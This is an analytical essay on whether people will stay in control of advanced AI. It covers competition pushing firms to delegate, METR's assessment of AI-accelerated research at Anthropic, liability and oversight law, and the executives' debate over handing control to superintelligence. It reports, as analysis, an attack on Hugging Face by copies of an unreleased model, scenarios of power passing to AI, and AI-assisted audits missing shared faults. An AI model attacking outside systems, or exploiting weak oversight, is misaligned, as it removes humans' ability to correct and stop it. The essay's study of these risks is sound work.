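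People working alone may not compete with AI working alone until fairly late. Sharma and colleagues expect them to compete first with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams win because they are faster, and the people in them mostly accept the assistant's suggestions, economically important work could drift away from human values while people are still nominally in charge of it.

### AI research as a test case

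The clearest real case is AI research. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

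The share of code that machines write is weak evidence of who is in control, since people can decide what to build without writing the code, as an architect does without laying bricks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, people working with Claude on engineering supply the goal but "no longer need to supply the method". In research, Claude matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is still much worse at judging which goals are worth pursuing.

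The amount of code is an equally poor guide to the pace of research. According to the same filing, daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times its 2024 level. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has examined what such a rise implies. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, such as deciding what to test, then the researcher would produce only twice as much code even if coding took no time at all. A 45-fold rise means that AI has sped up some of the other work too, or that much of the new code needs less thought than the old. A team can use the extra code to test many more ideas without finding good ones any more often.

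METR measured the speed-up more directly. Its staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the speed-up, and very tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. On a simple reading, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times its old pace.

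Anthropic's staff reported a far larger effect. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model said on average that it made them around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because staff answered with little effort and because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same factor. In May, METR had criticised a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

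METR's own estimate could be too high or too low. The index behind it covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate progress on other tasks, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But progress could speed up further as AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no major obstacle to that in the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this finding.

To judge whether Anthropic has lost control of its research, it helps to distinguish delegation, in which people give a decision to a machine but keep the practical ability to take it back, from a handover, which they can't in practice reverse. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make a similar distinction in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They argue that delegation alone does not permanently disempower anyone as long as people keep effective decision rights, other ways of getting the work done and institutions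 that can revise the arrangement.

By that test, Anthropic has delegated its research but not handed it over. Its researchers choose the goals and use the models mainly as assistants. No machine would stop them from going back to working without AI, and if METR is right, they would then progress at roughly half their present speed. But a company that gave up AI alone would be in the position of the firm that earns 6, and its researchers would have had less practice at the parts of the job they had delegated.

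Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seems to feel this pressure. On 12 September, while METR was still at work, he called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and President Trump disagreed. Asking everyone to slow down together makes sense if slowing down alone puts a company at a disadvantage. The call also shows that people inside such a race can see what is happening and try to get out of it, which the two firms in the example never do.

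### Would people notice, and would they resist?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would not necessarily notice they were losing influence and act together to stop it, because the pressures reinforce one another. If people use the state to protect their jobs, the companies that gain from replacing them can use their growing wealth to change both policy and public opinion.

A gradual loss of control may be hard to notice. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces could lose control through decreases too subtle to detect before people had already ceded authority. The evidence may also belong to a company. In the METR assessment, Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most useful. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish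 accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Competition therefore gave the company a reason to keep the public from seeing what was driving the speed-up. The public still learned that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, because the company had invited outsiders in.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, more broadly criticises accounts of a gradual loss of control, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for treating society as passive. He thinks they describe only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out feedback that slows the process, such as strikes, boycotts, new political parties and revolts. Such resistance has many precedents. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing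 machines in the early 1830s. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Jedlička adds that AI threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers were.

Jedlička expects societies to split. People whose living depends on AI companies could become "AI-loyalists", while those who lose work or independence become "anti-AI radicals", and the conflict between them could change how countries use AI. He also suggests that people could react to the mere expectation of overwhelmingly powerful AI strongly enough to redirect its development before it arrives. He calls this a "social singularity". Countries would probably take different paths because their laws, labour protections and political systems differ.

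In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on new data centres, as Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) noted. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on data centres in 41 local measures across 10 states, by CNBC's count, and sided against them in nearly every one, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

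The results support Jedlička on the main point, since people organised rather than watching passively. They mostly won, through ordinary local democracy and without breaking any machines. They also chose an effective target, because AI needs buildings, land and electricity, and progresses more slowly if it can't get them.

But the opponents were worried about electricity and water bills and air pollution more than about losing control to AI. They were resisting AI's present effects, whereas what Jedlička calls a social singularity is a reaction to its expected future. Their resistance also resembles what Christiano predicted, a widespread feeling that something had gone wrong and strong pressure for reform that was not well directed. A town that rejects a data centre protects its own water supply, but the company may build in another town, much as customers in the example moved to the country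 without a penalty. The vote doesn't affect which decisions the town's bank or employer gives to AI.

A data centre is also unusually easy to resist, because everyone nearby can see it. When a firm stops reviewing its AI's decisions, people have no building to object to and no date on which to vote. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want statistics that would show these changes, such as AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital, and the proportion of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI.

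History has not yet settled the matter. Jedlička admits that the Luddites' direct effect was often short-lived, that authorities can suppress an uprising and come out stronger, and that control could keep passing gradually to machines for a long time before unrest interrupted it. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people may object, but claim that objecting will work less well as governments and companies come to need the objectors less. On that view, resistance is more likely to work early, and the people who voted against data centres had an advantage because their towns still depended on them.

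### Would power pass to AI or to its owners?

When most people lose influence, other people or machines may gain it. The usual worry is that it would go to a few owners of AI. If wages shrink and profits grow, income goes to whoever owns the machines. Automated security forces would remove an old limit on tyranny, because a ruler would no longer need thousands of people willing to obey. Most people would then lose power to other people, while every machine did what its owner wanted.

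*How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper on liability for AI agents, gives a calmer answer. It argues that governments can tax and redistribute the economic returns from automation, with particular help for people who lose their jobs, and that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. This is a fair answer as long as votes keep their force, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. They describe a future in which elections continue but politicians rely on AI to tell them what to propose, how to write it and what existing law means.

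They also think that much of the power could pass from the owners to the AI systems, because AI labour will be too fast, too large and too complex for anyone to oversee closely. Christiano imagines investors who own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the money to affect the world, but whose advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. Their position resembles that of Hinton's contented chief executive. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's historical parallel of the English landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution in a very strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs as land came to matter less in the economy.

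The parallel is imperfect because the aristocrats lost to other people, who had ambitions of their own. For owners to lose control to AI systems, either the systems would have to pursue something other than their owners' wishes, or those wishes would have to stop making a difference. The example of the two firms suggests how the second could happen. An owner who insists on understanding every important decision has to keep human review, and a rival who trusts the machine will outgrow that owner's firm. Competition pushes owners to give up control just as it pushes them to replace their staff.

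An owner with no rivals would not face that pressure. If A and B merged, the single firm could keep its review and earn the combined 20, since no competitor could take its customers. Likewise, a state with no serious competitors could leave decisions to people, even if they took longer. So the arrangement most likely to keep AI under somebody's control may also leave everybody else with the least. Having many competing owners would spread power more widely at first, but each owner would have a reason to pass more of it to the machines. Agreements that bind all the competitors, like the penalty of 4, are a way to keep power spread out without losing it to machines, provided that people still have enough influence to make them.

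## Will law, ownership and institutions keep people in charge?

Agreements that bind every competitor are usually laws, and the sixth support for the belief in human control is that law will bind competitors in AI. Every machine belongs to somebody, regulators can forbid dangerous uses, and courts can make owners pay for damage. Steamboat companies, mines, meatpackers and airlines all competed at times by neglecting safety, until regulation made neglect expensive. People who hold this view expect the same to happen with AI.

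### AI at the speed of institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor make the strongest version of this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They distinguish a system's capability from its power. They call AI a tool that people "can and should remain in control of", and think this requires neither drastic new policies nor technical breakthroughs. They call AI "normal" because they expect people and organisations to decide how it changes society, and expect the changes to take decades. The word doesn't mean unimportant, since they also apply it to electricity and the internet.

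Their reason is that a better model changes little by itself. Somebody first has to turn it into a product that works reliably, which is harder than making one that usually works. Organisations then have to adopt the product and rearrange their work around it. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories. In a talk with the same title, Narayanan says that safety requirements, laws and social norms also slow adoption. He recalls Hinton saying in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect radiology to grow for decades, and Narayanan says this doesn't seem to be because anyone has identified something radiologists do better than AI.

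Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, so companies, regulators and users have many chances to intervene between a new capability and its effects. Many limits on AI's power also lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a model that became ten times better at medicine would still have no licence to prescribe drugs.

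To control AI within those limits, they rely on methods engineers already use. A fail-safe puts a system into a safe state when it malfunctions, and a circuit breaker stops it when it crosses a set threshold. Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets access only to what its task requires. They expect companies to adopt such methods mostly out of self-interest, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business, and they want regulation where self-interest falls short. According to a review on Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, they oppose only safety laws they consider overly aggressive, such as the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and not laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

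Critics doubt that the history of electricity tells us much about AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises their argument that very capable systems could learn on the job, adapt to each organisation and solve the problems that delay their own adoption. That is plausible for obstacles that come from a lack of know-how, such as fitting new software into a firm's old systems, but much less plausible for those that come from a lack of permission. An AI system can't give itself a medical licence, however good it is at medicine. It could only persuade people to grant one, or use someone else's.

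The attack on Hugging Face is a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor. Most of the attackers were copies of an unreleased model, so slow adoption by customers protected nobody. But the remedies Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would have helped. If the agents had been given access only to what the test required, they could not have reached another company's servers, and Hugging Face's own defenders did eventually shut them out. The incident is therefore evidence that risk can arise before deployment, and that ordinary security engineering works if companies also apply it in their own laboratories.

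### The view in November 2026

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say that many AI executives, and some of the industry's fiercest critics, expect superintelligence to overcome every practical obstacle. People with the opposite view treat existing professions and rules as fixed and try to protect them from AI. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both the technology and the obstacles seriously.

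Their central claim is still that human and organisational change will set the pace more than progress in capabilities will. They still see resilience, society's ability to absorb shocks and recover, as the main defence, and treat alignment as one defence among several.

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that keeping control of AI needed no drastic intervention, but in 2026 the three write that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change". They have also begun to measure how well AI can automate AI research, whereas the 2025 guide called self-improvement hypothetical. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced, which suggests that agents can't yet do open-ended research. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones.

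The two positions are compatible, because adapting to AI is a bigger job than controlling it, but there is some tension between them. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of new drugs, which AI may help to discover faster but which still need years of clinical trials. They want to know whether testing could become faster without losing its purpose. If it could, patients would benefit sooner, but regulators would have less time to notice problems. The 2025 essay's case for confidence rests partly on institutions being slow, so reforms that speed them up need to add other safeguards to replace the delay.

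### Somebody answers for the machine

In law, an AI system is property. It can't own a building, hold shares or sign a contract on its own behalf, so the money it earns belongs to a person or a company. People and companies are also responsible for its mistakes.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for its chatbot's mistake. The chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars.

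The threat of having to pay for damage can make a company careful even if no official understands its technology. Suppose a company earns $10 million a year from an AI system that has a 1% chance each year of causing $2 billion of damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year (0.01 × $2 billion). If the company had to pay for all the damage, it would lose money on average by running the system, and would make it safer or switch it off.

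This incentive can fail in two ways. If victims could prove what caused their losses only one time in four, the company would expect to pay $5 million a year and would keep the system running. It would also keep the system running if it had only $300 million, because it can't pay more than it has, so it would expect to lose only $3 million a year. Compulsory insurance for the full $2 billion would solve the problem of limited money, because the insurer would charge at least $20 million a year. It wouldn't solve the problem of proof, because the insurer would also expect to pay only one time in four.

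It is easier to prove what caused a harm in some fields than in others. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport, where a crash usually points to the vehicle or its driver, with social media, where researchers still dispute what harm recommendation systems have caused. The law may also offer less protection in practice than in theory. Charlotte Tschider writes in *Humans Outside the Loop*, a study of American law, that very few legal options exist when companies create unsafe AI products. So although every machine has an owner, the owner may not pay for the harm it causes.

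Ownership also doesn't guarantee control. Like Hinton's contented chief executive, someone could own a company and be legally in charge of it while an AI system made every decision. A legislature could also end the bar on machines owning things by giving AI rights like those of companies, which aren't human but can own property and sue.

### California's freeway ban

A government can act faster through permits than through lawsuits. California used its permit power on 11 November 2026 to bar Waymo from the state's freeways after the construction-closure incident. According to Fortune, the nationwide pause that followed was Waymo's second that year, though its cars kept running on city streets, where they were giving more than half a million rides a week. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that the company had issued two safety recalls by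 30 November and did not yet have a fix for one of them.

California didn't have to wait for an injury or prove fault in court. Waymo also did more than the state could order, since California has no authority over freeways elsewhere. Waymo had good reason to be cautious, because it needs regulators' goodwill wherever it operates. Narayanan and Kapoor think its rival Cruise fell behind in large part because it lost its licence.

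Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* describes an earlier problem that took longer to correct. A federal investigation began after Waymo cars passed stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta. Waymo identified a software fault and issued a voluntary recall, but officials in Austin later reported more incidents, so the first repair evidently was not enough.

Institutions can be in charge and still make a harmful choice. Waymo's analysis found that its cars are safer than human drivers on average. If they are as much safer on freeways, a long ban would lead to more injuries. Kapoor and colleagues cite resistance to self-driving cars as a case where protecting the status quo gets in the way of progress. But the average doesn't show how the cars behave in rare situations such as a closed freeway, so a pause while Waymo fixes the fault is easier to defend than a permanent ban.

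A state can act like this only within its own borders. Jedlička expects AI to spread at different speeds in different countries because their institutions differ, and notes that the Chinese Communist Party's control of the economy gives it tighter control over how AI is used there. Strong institutions like these may keep AI under somebody's control without giving most people any say in how it is used.

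### Rules that require human control

California used an ordinary permit to control Waymo. Governments have also begun to write rules and promises specifically about human control of AI.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to making human control a legal duty. It applies to high-risk systems, including AI for hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as machinery. The companies that supply these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to:

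- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or overrule or reverse what it produces
- stop it, with a button or something similar, so that it comes to a safe halt

When a system identifies people remotely, for instance by their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the Act allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

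These duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amendment moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their short statement is a political commitment, not a treaty, and it includes no way to check whether either side keeps it.

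Checking compliance with limits on military AI would be difficult even if both sides wanted it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how inspectors under a 1987 treaty measured neutrons from warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Researchers have no similar physical test for how a military AI system will behave or how much a commander depends on it.

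The statement also covers only the decision itself. A US military programme to connect sensors and commanders uses AI to sort and analyse incoming information, and one of its aims is to include nuclear command and communications. A president could therefore make the final decision based on information that AI had sorted and analysed. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a computer warning of five American missiles was false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. He was able to act as a check on the computer because he had his own grounds for doubting it.

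American states have concentrated on getting information from AI developers. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation go up to $1 million, at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. A fine alone is unlikely to outweigh a large competitive gain, though bad publicity might. Illinois goes further and will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, the first state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

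The White House has relied on voluntary promises. Companies signed its Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know the standards.

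In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the UK Prime Minister's Office on 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

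| Rule or promise | Legally binding? | On whom | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14, EU AI Act | Yes | Companies that supply high-risk AI in the EU, with related duties for its users | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| US–China statement on nuclear weapons | No | The two governments, politically | 16 November 2024 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2027 |
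| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes | Large frontier developers | Start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| White House accord | No | Companies that signed it | 29 September 2026, with auditors in place by 31 December |
| Manchester Compact | Not yet agreed | Countries that choose to join | No date yet |

On 5 December 2026, therefore, none of the six is both legally binding and in effect. Only Article 14 will give a particular person the legal power to overrule or stop a particular machine. The two state laws will help outsiders find out what developers are doing. Regulation requires that information, but developers could comply with both laws while handing ever more decisions to AI.

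### Can people do what the rules require?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that rules like Article 14 wrongly assume people can spot and correct a machine's mistakes. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies from around the world, all of which make this assumption. Some forbid decisions made by a machine alone, some insist that officials remain free to overrule the machine, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green reviews studies which suggest that people mostly can't spot or correct these mistakes, as the research on cockpits and control rooms also found.

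He argues that such rules are worse than useless, because they make it easier to adopt faulty systems. An agency can answer any objection to its software by saying a person makes the final decision. If the decision is wrong, the agency and the software company can blame that person, who had little chance of catching the error.

Article 14 makes suppliers responsible for designing systems that people can oversee, and it mentions over-reliance by name, which is better than only requiring a human signature. But it relies on overseers to stay aware of over-reliance, and Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. It also sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer has to catch.

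A better reply is that overseers do more than catch errors. A welfare official who can reverse a computer's decision gives the claimant someone to appeal to, who can hear facts the computer never had. The official doesn't need to spot the one bad decision in a thousand, because the claimant has pointed it out. This works only for people who know a decision has gone against them and have time to complain.

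Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of Green's point. They say that when a person must approve every action, usually either the person approves actions without properly checking them or the firm loses out to a less careful competitor. They see such approval as one extreme form of oversight, and prefer audits, along with monitoring that alerts a person only when something looks wrong.

Green's remedy is compatible with theirs. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. An agency could gather this evidence by slipping 50 cases with known errors into its reviewers' normal work. If they caught 10, the agency could estimate that they catch between about 10% and 34% of such errors, and could no longer present their review as a reliable safeguard. Lawmakers could add a test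 like this to Article 14 without changing its other requirements.

### If the checkers rely on AI too

Officials, auditors and judges will have good reasons to use AI. A company whose agents write millions of lines of code can't expect a human auditor to read them all, and a court can't read a million messages between agents without help. The safeguards that depend on these people's judgement will then depend partly on AI.

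Audits are the most exposed to errors that AI systems share. Suppose a company's AI reviewer misses 200 of 1,000 faults in its products. If an outside auditor's tools also miss a fifth of faults, but independently, only about 40 get past both. An auditor using the same model may miss the same 200 and issue a certificate without having found any new faults. METR's investigators faced a similar problem when they used a model to help analyse an attack involving copies of that model. Auditors can reduce the risk by using models from several developers and having people check a random sample of cases without AI. Disclosure laws have a similar weakness, because an official who reads an AI summary of a safety framework learns only what the summary includes.

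Courts will do better under laws that give them simple questions to decide. Under a negligence rule, a judge has to decide whether a developer took reasonable care, and may need an AI system to explain what reasonable care would have been. Under strict liability, the judge only has to decide whether the system caused the harm and who is responsible for it. Victims still have to prove the cause, but nobody has to evaluate the system's design.

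Once limits on access are in place, they don't depend on anyone's judgement of whether an agent is safe. If a bank won't let an agent move more than $1,000 a day without a human signature, the agent can't move $1 million in a day on its own, even if every auditor wrongly thinks it is safe. The agent must have no way to change the limit, and someone must check that it can't get around the limit by splitting a payment into small parts.

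Permits that expire can also stop a system when officials are confused, slow or divided. If a system must stop on 31 December unless a named person renews its permit, any failure to agree or act in time stops it. Under the New York and Illinois laws, by contrast, a developer that has met its reporting and audit duties can continue until somebody intervenes. An official could still renew a permit on an AI system's advice, but would have to do so in their own name.

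People can test all the other checks against harm they see for themselves. A highway patrol officer doesn't need software to notice a car driving onto a closed road, and a hospital can count deaths by hand. Regulators who keep collecting a few such figures without AI can discover that their AI-assisted audits have been missing something, although they may do so only after people have been hurt.

A legislature could still abolish any of these safeguards. If an AI system has recommended every renewal for ten years and nothing has gone wrong, lawmakers might well decide that a person no longer needs to sign and vote to make renewal automatic.

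## Should people ever hand control to machines on purpose?

If lawmakers made an AI system's permit renew automatically, they would be choosing to give up some control. The seventh assumption behind the belief in human control is that people will not make such choices on a large scale, even for machines that decide better than they do. In November 2026, the leaders of the largest AI companies argued publicly about whether people should make them.

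### The argument between the AI companies

In a lecture at Harvard on 22 October, Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, said the industry has largely accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of companies and governing bodies. He said people in the industry don't agree that this is good, but "share the intuition that it is inevitable" (*OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, The Harvard Crimson, 2026).

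In early November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence" and that this requirement should ultimately limit AI progress, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. On 22 November, two days after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as saying that avoiding a handover would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path".

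Mills (2026) named Anthropic, which neither man had done, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* on 25 November. Citing people familiar with internal discussions, she reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also recalled that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had said in February of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He had also said there would be many cases where people want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

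Amodei replied the same day in a long post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* prints in full. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and "a terrible idea" to turn over governance to AI. He distinguished this from letting AI complete a specific task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish, on which his view was "mixed". He wrote that automation would save many lives, but that people might want to limit AI that builds its own successors, or slow some uses to give workers time to adapt. He accused rival chief executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, sided with him against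 the slogans.

Mills's report and Amodei's denial conflict only in part. Mills was partly describing the views of Anthropic's staff, and Amodei's post doesn't settle what they think. But she also counted Amodei among those who think that refusing to hand over control could become irrational, and he says no careful reader of his work could conclude that he wants AI to govern. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the post consistent with Amodei's other public statements. The post did not mention the February remark, though the distinction covers it if Amodei was thinking of tasks like driving.

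These executives all reject government by AI, and all of them sell systems that take over more and more tasks. The wider debate contains three positions:

- People should always keep the final say.
- People should pass some decisions to AI once it has proved better and trustworthy.
- Machines may succeed humans altogether, and this would be acceptable or even good.

### When the machine decides better

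The case for handing decisions to AI rests on the harm that bad decisions do to people. Mills describes the reasoning that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it do so becomes irrational, or even unethical. Supporters of this view use driving as an example. Suppose human drivers in some country cause 1,000 deaths a year and machines would cause 200. Keeping people at the wheel would then cause 800 more deaths a year, many of them passengers and pedestrians, and a preference for being in charge is a poor justification to give their families.

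This reasoning works for driving because nearly everyone agrees what a bad drive is. It works less well for government. Suppose an AI could raise national income by 5% if it closed hundreds of village schools. Whether that is better depends on how much villages matter, and a society settles that question by governing itself. We can test whether a machine is better at reaching a goal, but not whether it has chosen the right one. AI might help people find out what they want, and Amodei's essays suggest using it to look for common ground among citizens, who could still reject what it finds.

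People could also refuse to be governed by a machine even if it governed well. Amodei notes that since ancient Greece and Rome, advocates of autocracy have promised better and faster decisions than democracy makes. He doubts the promise, but says that even if it were true, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security, and he applies the same argument to AI. Elon Musk has long predicted that superintelligence will leave humans "like pet Labradors". A well-kept Labrador has food, company and medical care but no say in where it lives, and most adults would find something missing from such a life, however kind the owner.

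Altman put this view bluntly. If curing cancer means that "you are going to lose all agency and control and voice in the future", he said, that is "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. But people can get a cure without giving up control, since a machine can design the drug while regulators approve it and patients decide whether to take it. They would have to give up control only for a benefit that depends on the machine having power over them, as it would if an AI prevented wars by overruling governments. Someone who thinks a nuclear war is likely this century might accept even that.

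Self-government also allows people to give power away. Voters already leave many decisions to unelected judges and regulators. If a majority voted for government by AI, that vote would seem as legitimate as any other, but voters might not get another election in which to reverse it.

### Can people take the decision back?

Handing over control differs from delegating a decision because people can't, in practice, take it back. Ezra Klein, in a column for The New York Times, imagines offering Americans a red button. If they press it, China becomes the world's leading power, so far ahead that Americans can barely understand what is happening at the frontier. In return, Americans become richer than ever, with new medicines, cheap energy and little need to work, but they can never regain control. Klein thinks some people in technology are proposing a more extreme version of this bargain, with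 AI in China's place.

Whoever handed control to machines would also be choosing for people not yet born. Every generation does this to some extent, through the debts, dams and constitutions it leaves behind. But later generations can amend a constitution or pull down a dam, whereas a handover would take away their means of reversing it. Refusing would affect them too, since some would die of diseases that AI might have cured, but those still alive could reverse the decision.

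An example shows how much the ability to reverse a choice can be worth. Suppose an AI system could run some public service and produce a benefit of 10 a year. If people keep the ability to take the service back, by paying for trained staff and a separate way of doing the work, the benefit falls to 8. There is a 5% chance that the system turns out badly and does 100 of damage a year until somebody stops it. Under delegation, people stop it after one year and get nothing from it afterwards. After a handover, they can't stop it. Over 50 years, the totals are:

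| | System works well (95%) | System turns out badly (5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | 400 | −100 | 375 |
| Handover | 500 | −5,000 | 225 |

The handover does better on average only if the chance of a bad outcome is below 2%. Nobody could establish that by experiment, because showing it at the usual 95% confidence level would take about 150 independent handovers without a failure, and the first failure would be permanent. Years of good performance under delegation are weaker evidence, because a system may behave differently when people can no longer stop it.

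The example favours delegation partly because of its numbers. If keeping the option open cost 5 a year instead of 2, the threshold would rise to just under 5%, and the two choices would be almost equally good. The example also assumes that people take back control only for good reasons, but they might dismiss a good system in a panic, or a president might dismiss it to win an election.

### A car, a central bank and an army

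To apply the test, it helps to ask whether the people affected could in practice notice a problem and return to another way of doing the job, in time and without more hardship than they could bear. A legal right to go back is not enough.

A passenger in a driverless taxi usually can't take the wheel, but can choose another ride next time. A state can take the cars off the road, as California did on its freeways in November 2026, and most adults still know how to drive. Letting software drive is therefore delegation for now.

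The use of driverless cars could become a handover of control without any change to the cars. Supporters of automation told Mills that people should eventually drive far less, if at all. Suppose nine journeys in ten were driverless and few people under 40 had a licence. If the state then discovered a dangerous fault, it would have to either leave the cars running or stop ambulances and food deliveries. It could avoid this by ensuring that several companies with separately written software shared the market, so it could take one fleet off the road while the others kept running.

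Many elected governments let unelected experts at a central bank set interest rates, because politicians facing an election are tempted to cut them too soon. In Britain, the government chooses the inflation target, and a committee at the Bank of England sets the rate to meet it.

Suppose the committee let an AI choose the interest rate. The committee would have weeks between decisions to read the AI's reasons and overrule it, and Parliament could still change the target or the law. But a change in rates can take a year or more to have its full effect on prices, so the committee couldn't wait for results to reveal a mistake. It would need economists who made their own forecasts without the AI. If the bank dismissed those economists, the committee could still overrule the AI but would have no sound basis for deciding when to do so.

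Taking the decision back might also alarm lenders who trusted the AI more than the committee. Some difficulty in taking it back is useful, since governments make central banks independent partly to stop politicians interfering on a whim. It should be hard enough to prevent that, but not so hard that a country can't change its mind after careful thought. If the AI also chose the target, it would be deciding how much unemployment people should put up with for stable prices, which is governing in Amodei's sense and no longer a task.

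Some warships carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because no sailor could react in time. The captain decides when to switch them on, and they fire only at close range. This hands over only a narrow kind of control, and the captain can take it back, but the risk is serious because a mistaken shot can't be recalled.

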